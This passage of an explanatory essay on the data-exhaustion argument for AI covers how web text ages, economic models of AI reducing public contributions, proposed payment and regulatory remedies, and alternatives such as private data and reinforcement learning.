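### Tests on a decade of web crawls

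These early experiments used one kind of text at a time, while developers train on text from across the web. Two recent studies using dated snapshots from Common Crawl confirm that web text ages, and also test whether old text can do harm.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three web datasets, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. They tested every model on every year and compared its loss with that of the model trained on the test year. The extra loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test. It was larger when a model predicted text newer than its training data, as every model in use must, than when it predicted older text.

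Some of this change comes from the crawler. The sharpest break in all three datasets was in 2017, when Common Crawl began to collect from two or three times as many distinct hosts. An experiment on web crawls therefore measures changes in what the archive collects as well as in how people write.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether old text was worth including by training some models on all the web text up to a given year and others on only the most recent five years of that text, with the same number of tokens. The models trained on recent text were usually better at predicting the next year's web pages and biomedical papers, but there was no clear difference for scientific papers on arXiv. The researchers advise developers to use older text less often but not to discard it.

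In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated eleven years of monthly updates to a model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on the May 2013 crawl, and then on each of the 113 crawls up to July 2024 in turn. In one version, each update used only the new month's text. In another, each update drew equally on every month so far, a technique called replay. The table shows the loss (lower is better) on test text from around the time of each update, compared with that of a model trained on all the months together.

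| Test text | New text only | Equal replay of all months |
|---|---|---|
| Programming questions on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.087 |
| Documentation for PyTorch, released in 2016 | −0.002 | 0.119 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.025 |
| Documentation for NumPy, released in 1995 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

Old text made the model worse at predicting material about a new software library but better at predicting material about an old one. Crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful for mathematics questions.

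Both studies used a fixed amount of training, so every old page took the place of a newer one. The results show that a developer with more text than it can use should favour recent text on fast-moving subjects, but not that old text does harm when there is room for both. A developer who is short of data has that room, and would still benefit from adding a page half as useful as a new one.

Old text also prevents forgetting. When Li and colleagues updated a model with only new text, it became much worse at predicting earlier web pages. An even mix of new and old text, with gradually smaller adjustments to the model, roughly matched retraining from scratch every two years, which took 2.6 times as much computation.

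### Knowledge cutoffs and cheaper updates

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. Developers often publish a single date, but a model's knowledge can end earlier for some sources than for others. *Dated Data*, a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues, estimated the effective cutoff for each source from the model's perplexity on monthly versions of Wikipedia and news. *FinCutBench* (2026), a test of models' financial knowledge, describes this approach and newer ones that look for the last month a model can recall.

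One likely reason for the difference is that recent crawls contain a lot of old material. In the 2024 and 2025 crawls used in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026), only 30 to 40 percent of the addresses were new. The rest had been crawled before, and their pages may or may not have changed since. A training set can therefore end in June 2025 and still consist mostly of pages that the crawler first found years earlier.

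An unknown training cutoff is a practical problem for users. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLMLagBench* that a model may mix outdated facts with general knowledge as it works through a question. The user then gets a plausible answer with no sign that part of it is out of date.

Developers can update a finished model through continued pretraining, which resumes next-token training on newer text. Öncel and colleagues did this with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using only educational web pages from after each model's cutoff. Five of the six then did better on questions about news events after their original cutoff, and the average score across all six rose by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average score on thirteen tests of general ability changed by no more than 0.01.

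The gains were modest, and the averages combine many answers that improved with many that got worse. The best result came from a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which corrected 25 percent of its answers to true-or-false questions about recent events but changed 13 percent from right to wrong. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of pre-1918 Polish text and models trained on it, cites a similar 2022 finding by Luu and colleagues that continued pretraining recovered only part of the performance that models had lost through ageing across eight tasks.

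Updating the model took very little text, which is the most important result for the exhaustion argument. Six billion carefully selected tokens worked as well as 40 billion from a broader selection, and most of the improvement came in the first third of training. A full pretraining run uses trillions of tokens. If this holds for larger models, keeping a model's facts current depends much more on the quality of new text than on its volume.

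Overtraining may make models harder to update. Among six models, those that had already seen the most tokens per parameter learned the least from new text, with one exception. This only suggests a pattern, because the sample is small and the models also differ in design and data. If the pattern is real, overtraining makes models harder to update as well as using up the stock of text faster.

*TiMoE* (2025) instead proposes training a separate component on each period's text. Developers can then add a component for a new period without changing the older ones, so new text doesn't overwrite old knowledge.

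### Illustration: a stock that loses value

A simple calculation shows why the flow of new text would matter even with a very large stock. It is an illustration with assumed numbers. Suppose that the stock is worth 300 trillion tokens of fresh text, the size that Epoch AI estimated, and that its value halves every seven years. The rate of loss, δ, is ln 2 / 7, or 0.099 a year, which is about 10 percent. If S is the effective stock and F is the new text added each year, then

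dS/dt = F − δS

The stock stays level when F equals δS. Here that takes about 30 trillion new tokens a year, all of which replace value lost to age.

Now suppose that the flow halves to 15 trillion tokens a year. After t years, the effective stock is

S(t) = F/δ + (300 − F/δ) × e^(−δt)

with F and S in trillions. After seven years it is about 226 trillion tokens, and it heads towards about 150 trillion. The number of pages has gone on rising all this time.

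A half-life of seven years is at the short end of what Valavi and colleagues measured, since their exponential fit for all of Reddit gives 8.2 years. The next table repeats the calculation with 8.2 years and with their half-lives for three subjects, each time assuming that the whole stock of data ages at that rate.

| Half-life | New text needed each year to stay level | Effective stock seven years after that flow halves |
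|---|---|---|
| 169 years (history) | 1.2 trillion tokens | 296 trillion |
| 12.8 years (technology) | 16 trillion | 253 trillion |
| 8.2 years (all of Reddit) | 25 trillion | 233 trillion |
| 3.0 years (world news) | 70 trillion | 179 trillion |

The choice between seven and eight years hardly matters, but the subject of the text does. If people wrote less, a collection of news would become much less useful, while a collection of writing about history would be little affected.

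The calculation treats all 300 trillion tokens as fresh at the start, which overstates their value. If people had written them at an even pace over the previous twenty years, a seven-year half-life would already have reduced their value to that of about 130 trillion fresh tokens. The calculation also uses a fixed yearly discount, although the theory behind the measurements implies that large datasets lose a bigger share of their value than small ones. On the other hand, the half-life comes from a small model's predictions of Reddit posts, and it would be far too short for a model that mostly does mathematics.

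### Search tools and text that lasts

One reply is that a model doesn't need to remember recent facts if it can look them up. Developers connect models to search engines, and the software adds the pages it finds to the model's context, the text it can draw on as it answers. The model then gets the facts from those pages and uses what it learned in training mainly to read them.

There is good evidence that giving a model recent text to read can make up for old training data. Lazaridou and colleagues gave two models news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them. One model's training text ended in 2008 and the other's in 2009, and they scored exactly the same. Without an article to read, models whose training text ended years before 2019 did much worse at naming that year's government officials. Unfamiliar words also become much easier to predict once they have appeared in the context.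 An outdated model's perplexity on newly common words was 695 at their first appearance in an article and 76 at the second, if the first was still within its memory.

Search tools go out of date too, though. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) points out that many search systems rely on models trained on a fixed snapshot of text, so they gradually get worse at matching new questions with new documents. Updating the search model can fix this. It is harder to fix cases where the main model doesn't search because it already has an answer that used to be correct.

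Another reply is that much of what models learn hardly ages. Grammar changes slowly, a proof stays valid, and a novel from 1850 is as good a source on 1850 as it ever was. Li and colleagues trained one model only on the May 2013 crawl, and it scored 48.5 on 22 general tests. Three times as much further training, on eleven years of newer text, raised the best score to only 50.1. Some developers want only old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists several such projects, including a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained entirely on English from before 1913.

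Together, these replies greatly weaken the claim that the whole stock of data is losing its value. Most of its value for teaching language and reasoning should last, and search can supply many of the facts that go out of date. Staleness remains a problem for uses that depend on recent habits as well as recent facts. A coding assistant may have learned from thousands of examples of a function that the latest version of a library has renamed, and it can write the old name without anything prompting it to check. Slang is difficult because people use new expressions, or old ones in new senses, well before anyone publishes an explanation. Answers about news can be out of date whenever a model relies on memory instead of searching.

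Search also depends on someone publishing the answer. *Still Fresh?* (2026) tested this with 203 technical questions about LangChain, a fast-changing toolkit for building software with language models. A collection of code and documentation from October 2025 still contained documents that supported answers to 202 of the questions, partly because some functions had moved to competing toolkits that were also in the collection. This is encouraging for subjects in which developers maintain public documentation. When the documentation doesn't cover a fault, a search tool can find the solution only if a user has worked it out and posted it publicly.

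## The case that AI weakens the incentive to make new data

The third part of the data exhaustion argument is that AI gives people fewer reasons to publish. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot doesn't post the question on a forum, so nobody answers it publicly. The programmer benefits, but later readers and AI developers who could have trained on the answer lose out. Economists call this kind of loss to outsiders an externality. In some recent economic models it is large enough to leave everyone worse off, including the people who chose to use AI, while in others AI improves what people contribute.

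Each model describes an equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Two compare people's welfare, meaning their benefits minus costs, with and without AI. Others measure how far a market falls short of the best possible outcome, or track the size of a public archive. These results are theoretical and don't show whether people have published less.

### A chatbot beside a forum

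*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) models users who choose in each round between a chatbot and a human forum. The chatbot loses value each round until it is retrained. The forum loses value as people leave, because fewer remain to answer questions. More users, though not necessarily all, choose the service that had the higher value in the previous round. The chatbot's owner earns money from each user, pays for each retraining and decides when to retrain, while the forum does nothing in response.

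In the paper's main example, the chatbot is worth 3 right after training and loses half its value each round. The forum is worth 1 − p, where p is the share of users who choose the chatbot. With no chatbot, each user would get 1 per round, or 20 over 20 rounds. If the owner trains the chatbot only once, the average user gets 3 in the first round and 1.43 in the second, but only 0.34 in the fifth. Many users then return to the forum. About a third keep choosing the chatbot, because users in the model choose imperfectly, so the forum never fully recovers. Over 20 rounds, the average user gets about 12.

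In this example, the owner earns more by training in 7 of the 20 rounds than by never retraining or following any other plan, and users then do better than they would with the forum alone. But the most profitable plan can also harm users. Suppose everyone starts with the chatbot and always picks whichever service was better in the previous round. The forum is then empty and worth nothing, so even a badly outdated chatbot beats it. The owner keeps every user without ever retraining, and each user gets a total of about 6 instead of 20. They would all gain by going back to the forum together, but nobody gains by going back alone. The result resembles Braess's paradox in traffic, in which a new road can lengthen everyone's journey.

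This outcome depends on the owner having no competitor, since a rival that retrained more often would win the users. The model is too optimistic in another respect, because retraining always restores the chatbot to its full value, even if nobody has posted on the forum for years. The harm therefore comes from too little retraining, and the model leaves out the possibility that there is nothing new to train on.

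### A public archive that needs new answers

*When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation* (Sun, 2026) models the supply of new text. In the model, people on a question-and-answer site build up a public archive, part of which goes out of date each period. Each person has a problem, which may be routine or new. They first try to solve it privately, with a search engine or AI, and if that fails they decide whether to post it. They also decide whether to spend time answering other people's questions or doing their own work. Only public answers to new problems add to the archive.

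AI can slow the archive's growth in two ways. It can reduce the number of new problems people post (Sun's "flow margin") by solving some of them privately. It can also reduce the chance that a posted question gets an answer (the "resolution margin"). This can happen because AI makes people's own work more productive, so they give up more by volunteering and some contributors leave.

An earlier model by Joshua Gans (2024), which Sun builds on, leads to a more hopeful conclusion. In that model, AI answers the easy questions and leaves the harder ones, which are more valuable to answer. Contributors become more willing to answer them, and the overall quality of contributions rises.

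An example with assumed numbers shows how both can be right. Suppose that before AI, people post 20 routine questions and 20 new ones. Twenty contributors can each take one question, and together they answer 80 percent of the questions they take. AI then cuts the posted questions to 5 routine and 15 new ones. Because the remaining questions are more worthwhile, contributors now answer 90 percent of those they take.

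| | Contributors | Questions posted | Chance of an answer | New problems answered publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 40 | 40% | 8.0 |
| With AI, nobody leaves | 20 | 20 | 90% | 13.5 |
| With AI, half leave | 10 | 20 | 45% | 6.8 |
| With AI, 70 percent leave | 6 | 20 | 27% | 4.1 |

If all the contributors stay, Gans is right, and the archive grows faster even though people ask half as many questions. If half of them leave, the archive grows more slowly, although each question has a slightly better chance of an answer. So a rising answer rate does not prove that a site's archive is healthy.

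The last row matches a pattern that Sun proposes as a test. On a site short of contributors, fewer questions should raise the answer rate. If the number of questions and the answer rate both fall, private use of AI can't be the whole explanation, and contributors must be leaving too.

Gans's effect also requires contributors who care how much their answers add to public knowledge. In Sun's version, contributors who answer only for enjoyment or reputation are no more willing to help when the mix of questions improves.

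Sun also finds that a small archive can keep shrinking, because it makes questions harder to answer and so fewer people answer them. A large archive improves the AI tools that draw contributors away. In Sun's numerical example, where 15 percent of the archive goes out of date each period, the archive settles at 2.64 units without AI and 1.55 with it, a fall of about 41 percent. If the archive drops below roughly 0.15 units, it shrinks to nothing. AI barely changes that threshold but leaves the archive closer to it.

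Sites with many routine questions are the most exposed, because AI takes more of their traffic and saves their contributors more time on their own work. Sun therefore expects a general programming site to suffer more than one for research mathematics.

A smaller archive does not necessarily leave people worse off, since AI also solves their problems. Sun does not calculate the net effect on welfare. Contributors who leave may keep producing knowledge elsewhere, such as inside companies. That would limit the loss to society but would not give outside developers text to train on.

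Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) do analyse welfare, in a model that Sun compares with this one. In their model, AI advice replaces some of the effort people would have put into learning, which would have added to general knowledge as well as helping the learner. If people reduce their effort sharply enough when good advice is available, general knowledge can collapse.

### When AI gets worse with use

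In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) assume that AI gets worse the more people use it. They attribute this to model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety when developers train models on the output of earlier ones.

In their model, people work in random pairs and split the benefit equally. Each person can work by hand, use AI or do nothing. Work by hand is worth b. If a share x of people use AI, work done with AI is worth

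a(x) = b − mx

where m is the strength of the decline. The values from one of their examples are b = 4.5 and m = 2, with a cost of 2 for working by hand and 1.5 for using AI.

Without AI, everyone works. Each person's half of 4.5 is more than the cost of 2, so each person is better off working whatever their partner does. Everyone ends up with 4.5 − 2 = 2.5.

Once AI is available, a person who switches to it saves 0.5. The work is now worth 2x less, but the partner bears half of that, so the person who switched loses only x. Switching pays as long as x is below 0.5, and use therefore rises until half the population uses AI. Average welfare is

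W(x) = 2.5 + 0.5x − 2x²

which comes to 2.25 when x is 0.5. People who still work by hand also get 2.25, because half of their partners now contribute work worth 3.5 instead of 4.5.

Welfare would be highest, at about 2.53, if only 12.5 percent of people used AI. In equilibrium, four times as many people use it because each user takes account of only a quarter of the harm they cause. When a share x of people use AI, one more user causes a loss of 4x. The user and their partner each bear x. The extra use also makes the tool slightly worse for other AI users, who split the remaining 2x equally with their own partners.

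Baumann and colleagues prove that the loss occurs even if a(x) is not a straight line. For any work that people would do without AI, welfare is lower than it was before AI if the work reaches a stable equilibrium in which some people use AI and others work by hand. The loss equals the share of people using AI times the cost each saves, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 here. The next table gives the results for other values of m.

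| Strength of decline (m) | Share using AI | Welfare | Best share | Welfare at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.00 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 2.60 | 62.5% | 2.66 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.00 | 25% | 2.56 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.25 | 12.5% | 2.53 |
| 4 | 25% | 2.38 | 6.25% | 2.52 |

AI raises welfare above 2.5 only if m is below 0.5. The damage is greatest at m = 1, where AI has become much worse but everyone still uses it. A steeper decline does less harm because more people then go back to working by hand.

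The model's results are much more favorable to AI where people would not otherwise do the work at all. If b is 3.5, half the benefit no longer covers the cost of working by hand, so nobody works. With AI and m = 2, a quarter of people do the work and welfare rises from zero to 0.375. Baumann and colleagues put automated transcription and conversation summaries in this group. They give journalism, fiction and scientific research as examples of work that people would do anyway and where AI output feeds back into training.

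AI can do more harm when people carry habits from routine work into valuable work. Baumann and colleagues also consider a case, with new parameter values, in which people must use the same method for both. When people do only valuable work, AI lowers welfare from 2.00 to 1.88. When routine work takes up 56 percent of their time, AI lowers it from 1.55 to 0.80, because AI is so convenient for routine tasks that everyone uses it for everything. Above 62.5 percent, AI raises welfare, because without it people would stop working altogether.

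The theorem's weight depends on its assumptions, one of which is that partners share the benefit of each person's work. If each person kept the whole value of their own work, AI use would rise to 25 percent in the main example and welfare would be 2.5, the same as without AI. The decline in quality would cancel out AI's advantage without causing a net loss.

Another assumption is that AI never does better work than people, which is already untrue of some tasks. If AI's work started out more valuable than human work and still declined with m = 2, it would raise welfare only if its starting value were above 6.0, a third higher than that of human work. A smaller m would lower this threshold. Baumann and colleagues chose their values of m for illustration, not from measurements.

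Developers can also respond in ways that the model leaves out. They can filter AI-written text from their training data, and if a new AI system turns out worse, they can keep the old one. Quality would then fall mainly because the old system's knowledge goes out of date, which happens more slowly for most subjects.

### A dominant buyer of creative work

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Market Design for AI* that paying creators for the work AI companies train on helps, but that a dominant buyer will pay too little. In their model, a single AI firm offers each creator a price, and creators then choose how much effort to make. More effort makes their work more accurate, but each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. Creators also follow a common trend, or share a common bias, to different degrees. Original creators hardly follow it, so their work contains information that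 the firm can't get from anyone else.

Take an original creator who adds 1 to the model's value with each unit of effort, and for whom effort h costs h²/2. The best outcome for society is h = 1, where another unit would cost as much as it adds. At a price of p per unit, the creator supplies h = p. The firm gains h and pays h × h, so its profit is

h − h²

which is highest at h = 0.5. The firm stops at half the best level because buying more means paying a higher price for every unit, including those it could have had for less. Economists call this kind of market power monopsony.

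The shortfall is smaller for conventional creators. When many of them follow the same trend, most of what each adds is already in the others' work. The value of another unit of effort is then A/h², where h is the effort they have already made and A is a constant. The best level of effort satisfies h = A/h², but the firm chooses the level that satisfies 2h = A/h², which is 1/∛2 of the best level, or about 79 percent.

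Dai and colleagues call this difference the originality penalty. Original creators may well receive a higher price per unit, but their effort still falls further below the level that would be best for society. As a result, the firm's training data contains too little of the work that is hardest to replace.

Dai and colleagues then consider what happens as the model improves over time. Conventional creators rely on it more and their work becomes more alike, so the firm learns less from each new piece and offers less for it. Original creators receive the same offer, so some may leave. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision", because the model's success damages the supply of data needed to improve it further.

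If original work is worth 1 to the firm, the highest price the firm will pay approaches the share of creators who are original as the value of conventional work falls to zero. That limit is 0.5 when there are equal numbers of original and conventional creators, and 0.1 when there are nine conventional creators for every original one.

If all the original creators left, even an unlimited amount of conventional work could not raise the model's accuracy above a ceiling. With the constants in the paper's formula set to 1, that ceiling is 0.62, compared with 1 if the model had no influence on creators. A ceiling would exist even without AI, because an error that everyone shares never averages out, but reliance on AI lowers it.

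The long-run argument is weaker than the basic point about underpayment. Dai and colleagues assume that the firm pays everyone the same price because it can't tell who is original, and they acknowledge that a firm that could tell would keep paying original creators enough to retain them. They also assume that the firm considers only immediate profit. Finally, they calculate what would happen if the original creators left, but don't prove that those creators will leave.

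### Why the models disagree

One objection to the pessimistic models is that the damage should correct itself. If AI output gets worse, or there is far too much of it, human work becomes scarcer and more valuable, which gives people a reason to return to producing it.

This happens even in the model by Baumann and colleagues. If everyone used AI in the main example, each person would get 1.0, but someone who went back to working by hand would get 1.5, so people would keep going back until only half used AI.

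Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, describes a similar recovery on a platform where creators publish for an audience. AI produces too much of some kinds of content and too little of others. A work's revenue is proportional to

(p/q)^α

where p is the demand for that kind of content, q is the supply and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and supply falls to a quarter of demand, each work earns twice as much as it would if the two were equal. That draws some creators back to making content by hand.

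In both models the recovery stops too soon. In Baumann's, AI use at equilibrium is still four times the best amount. On Chaimanowong's platform, scarce kinds of content must pay enough extra to cover the cost of working by hand, so they remain scarce. If creators could already cover their costs without AI, audiences end up less engaged than before AI. In the long-run model by Dai and colleagues, the price does not rise when original work becomes scarce, because the firm can't pay more for that work alone.

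So the optimistic case requires people who do scarce and valuable work to receive most of its value, in money or in other ways. Better AI can then lead people to concentrate on the work it does badly. But too few people return to that work if most of its value goes to partners, strangers or a dominant buyer.

The models also differ on whether contributors can leave for a better use of their time when AI arrives. They can in Sun's model but not in Gans's. This could vary a great deal between sites. Retired experts who answer questions for pleasure may stay, while working programmers whose time has become more valuable may leave.

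In the model by Dai and colleagues, creators who receive no payment for training data do no work at all. But many people write for readers, for their reputation or because they enjoy it, and did so long before AI companies wanted their text. The model therefore describes professional publishers better than hobbyist restaurant reviewers.

### Copyright and collective bargaining

Dai and colleagues argue that creators have too little reason to work under either of the two usual positions on copyright, which are that AI companies may train on published work for free or that they need each owner's permission. They propose an intermediary that bargains with the AI firm on behalf of many creators, as collecting societies license music for songwriters. It would pay creators the full value of each extra unit of work and use fixed payments to divide the gains.

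The table applies this to the original creator from the earlier example. It assumes that the intermediary costs nothing to run, that both sides have equal bargaining power, and that neither gets anything if they fail to agree.

| Arrangement | Creator's effort | Creator's gain | AI firm's gain | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copyright, with the firm setting the price | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
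| Intermediary | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The creator's gain doubles and the firm loses nothing. The fixed payments are essential because with only a price of 1 per unit, the firm would pay out everything it gained and have no reason to take part.

The main obstacle is that the intermediary needs to know how original each creator is. Dai and colleagues assume that it does, and they do not regard the scheme as a finished policy. In the United States, the scheme would probably also need an exemption from antitrust law, because it lets sellers agree on prices.

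The row for free use is too pessimistic about people who have other reasons to write. It also applies only to future work. Existing text is there whether or not developers pay for it, so free use adds to the stock available for training but may reduce the flow of new text.

### Bonuses and subsidies for human work

A platform that wants to pay creators more for working by hand often can't tell whether they did. Chaimanowong proposes a fixed bonus for every work whose revenue passes a threshold, which doesn't require an AI detector. AI tends to produce too much of the same kinds of content, so those works earn little. High revenue is a sign of content that the audience wants and AI rarely supplies, and creators who can make it by hand have the most to gain from the bonus. The platform recovers the cost through higher engagement, and future training data contains more human work.

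This bonus looks like the easiest of the payment schemes to introduce, because platforms already know what each work earns. But it only works if steering AI towards scarce content takes creators a lot of effort. If a detailed prompt is enough, AI users will collect the bonus too. It also favours popular work, so it would do little for a careful answer to a technical question that only a few hundred people need. And platforms may not want to pay. In a model by Luo and colleagues (2025), which Chaimanowong summarises, payments made creators better off, but the platform's profit was highest without the payments.

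Governments could instead subsidise data of proven human origin. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026) derives a formula for the best subsidy, which is the drift of AI-written data away from human data divided by twice the cost weight placed on collapse. The formula is hard to accept as a guide to policy because the subsidy shrinks as collapse becomes more costly, when one would expect it to grow, and the paper only sketches its proofs. A more plausible result is that if only sellers know which data is human, no scheme that relies on observing what they do can always achieve the best mix. Sellers of AI-written text would have an incentive to claim the subsidy, so the policy's success would depend on how reliable the proof of origin is.

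### Fees, labels and limits on AI

In the model by Baumann and colleagues, a fee on AI use would directly correct the overuse. A fee of 0.375 in the main example would cut use from 50 to 12.5 percent. If the government returned the money to everyone, welfare would rise from 2.25 to 2.53. A ban would raise it only to 2.5, because it would also stop AI use that does more good than harm.

The same fee would be a mistake for work that people do only because AI exists. In the example with b = 3.5, it would end AI use and eliminate the gain of 0.375. A good fee would therefore have to vary by kind of work, and governments would need to know how fast AI declines with use in each kind.

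Baumann and colleagues recommend detecting and labelling AI-written text so that developers can keep it out of training data. In their model, this reduces m. If labelling cut m from 2 to 0.4, welfare would rise from 2.25 to 2.60. But if it only halved m, to 1, welfare would fall to 2.00, because everyone would use the improved tool even though its output would still be much worse than human work. Labelling that works half the time could therefore be worse than none if nothing else discourages overuse.

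Taitler and Ben-Porat suggest that regulators limit how long a chatbot can go without retraining. They give a test that, if passed, guarantees that users are better off than with the forum alone. When the regulator doesn't know how many people use the chatbot, the test is so strict that even a chatbot that retrained in every round would fail it in their main example. They show that a survey of usage can make the test much more precise. The limit would help people whose chatbot is out of date, but it would not bring anyone back to the forum to write the answers that retraining needs.

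In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the remedy is to make AI deliberately less accurate so that people have more reason to learn for themselves. This protects general knowledge, but everyone who needs a good answer now gets a worse one.

Sun prefers to leave AI's answers as they are and publish more of them. When a chatbot searches a site, finds no existing answer and then solves the problem, it could invite the user to post the solution. In Sun's numerical example, the trap disappears if people publish the solutions to just over half of the new problems they solve privately with AI. Sharing would not bring back contributors who have left, so sites would still have to reward people who answer the remaining questions. Some conversations are also private, and someone would have to check what goes into the archive.

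Sun's proposal would add solutions that AI helped to write to public archives, while Baumann and colleagues want to keep that kind of text out of training data. The two proposals are compatible if users test a solution before posting it and label it as AI-assisted. Programmers can often test a solution by running the code, but readers have no equally quick way to check an essay or medical advice.

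## The case that data need not limit progress

Those who think data need not limit progress argue that models can learn from more than public human text. They point to private text, to images and video, to the fact that people learn a language from a small number of words, and to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own training data by attempting tasks. The evidence for reinforcement learning is by far the strongest. Results from 2026 have weakened the objections that it only refines what a model learned from human text and that people must build every task by hand. They have done less to answer the objection that many valuable tasks can't be checked automatically.

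### Private text, images and video

Public web pages are a small part of what people record. Villalobos and colleagues roughly estimated the size of some of the rest, converting images and video to equivalent text tokens.

| Source | Estimated tokens | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Text on closed platforms | 760 trillion | Four social media sites, scaled up by their share of web traffic |
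| Instant messages | Over 1,000 trillion | 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps in 2020 |
| Email | 625 trillion a year | 300 billion emails a day, a tenth of them unique |
| Images | 300 trillion | Ten years of photographs at 30 tokens each |
| Video | 1,350 trillion | Ten years of YouTube at 30 tokens a second, scaled up by traffic |

The paper's figure for video looks too low. People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. At 30 tokens a second, ten years of uploads is nearly 300 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. The corrected figure implies about 4,000 trillion tokens for all video. Even if each of those tokens were as useful as a token of good text, they would postpone the shortage by only about three years, because demand grows so fast.

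The conversion rate is also very uncertain. Thirty tokens per image is a compromise between a study that put an image at three tokens or more and image software that often uses hundreds. The estimates for images and video could therefore be ten times too high or too low.

Speech is the part of video most like text. Even if people talked at 150 words a minute through every YouTube video, ten years of uploads would yield only about 30 trillion tokens of transcript, a tenth of the estimated stock of usable public text. The usable amount would be smaller after removing music, silence and repetition.

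It is less clear what pictures teach a model about language. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aghajanyan and colleagues that found some benefit from training on an even mix of text and another kind of data. Other sources, such as genome sequencing, are larger but further from language. One forecast was that sequencing would produce up to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025, but it is hard to see how DNA data would help a model with language tasks such as explaining a contract.

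Private messages are at least real language. The main obstacle is that using them would violate the privacy of people who never expected their messages to become training data. Rival companies also hold different parts of this text, so no single training run is likely to use it all.

### Learning from fewer words

People show that a learner can master a language with very little text. Someone who heard speech at 150 words a minute for twelve hours every day would have heard about 790 million words, or roughly a billion tokens, by age 20. Real people hear and read far less, but even that is less than one forty-thousandth of the 45 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash.

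The comparison somewhat favors people, who also learn by seeing, touching, acting and being corrected by others, and whose brains evolution has shaped for learning language. Models also learn far more facts than any person knows. A better learning method might extract grammar and reasoning from a billion tokens, but not the tax law of a country that those tokens never mention.

Training methods are improving, though. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given performance falls about 2.5-fold a year (range 1.3 to 6.3). Nobody knows how much of this comes from better use of data. If the savings are split equally between model size and text, the text needed would fall about 1.6-fold a year, offsetting roughly half of the growth in demand. The savings in text could continue after developers had used all of it, which would have the same effect as the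 stock growing by 60 percent a year.

David Silver, a reinforcement learning researcher known for game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, thinks AI should not start from human knowledge. He argued at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, according to Physics World, that giving AI what people already know leaves open how it "can learn for itself to solve problems".

### A worked example of reinforcement learning

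In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

A model might be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, but 6 are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. The model makes eight attempts, writing out its reasoning each time. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A program checks only the final number and gives a reward of 1 for 46 and 0 for anything else.

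| Number of attempts | Method | Answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Subtracted the numbers counted twice | 46 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 4 | Forgot to subtract them | 52 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Subtracted them, but also counted 100 | 47 | 0 | −0.25 |

The average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward gives the attempt's advantage, as *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* explains (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The training program then uses the advantages to adjust the model's parameters, without anyone having to show the model where it went wrong. It makes the tokens in the two correct attempts more probable and the tokens in the other six less probable, in proportion to their advantages.

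Suppose a simplified model chooses only once, between a right method and a wrong one, and picks the right one with probability p = 0.25. With a step size of 1, the update on average raises the right method's score by p(1 − p), or 0.19, and lowers the wrong method's score by the same amount. This multiplies the odds of the right method by e^0.375, or 1.45, so its probability rises from 25 to 33 percent. Two more updates raise it to 43 and then 55 percent. Real training takes much smaller steps, spread over thousands of problems.

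If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so tasks have to suit the model's current ability. Barber and Denain gathered views for an Epoch AI newsletter from 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build training tasks. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, and one suggested that developers might drop a task once the rate reached about 70 percent.

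A small set of problems can generate a lot of training data in this way. Khatri and colleagues used about 53,000 mathematics problems, and in each training step the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. A thousand such steps produce 768,000 attempts, which at up to 14,000 tokens each amount to up to about 11 billion tokens that no person had to write.

### The "era of experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) agree with the exhaustion argument that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human text that could improve a strong model. They conclude that models should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and argue that this kind of data will eventually dwarf human data. Their best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language that software can check. It started with about 100,000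 proofs by human mathematicians and generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning.

Silver and Sutton also argue that human data limits how capable a model can become. A model trained to imitate people from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and more text from the period would not have corrected it. Human graders create a similar problem, because they can't reward a good strategy that they fail to recognise. Silver and Sutton therefore want "grounded" rewards, which are based on what happens after the model acts. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, for example, and a language tutor from exam results. They expect models to learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation.

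Their position paper contains no new experiments. Its most impressive examples come from games and formal mathematics, where success has an exact definition.

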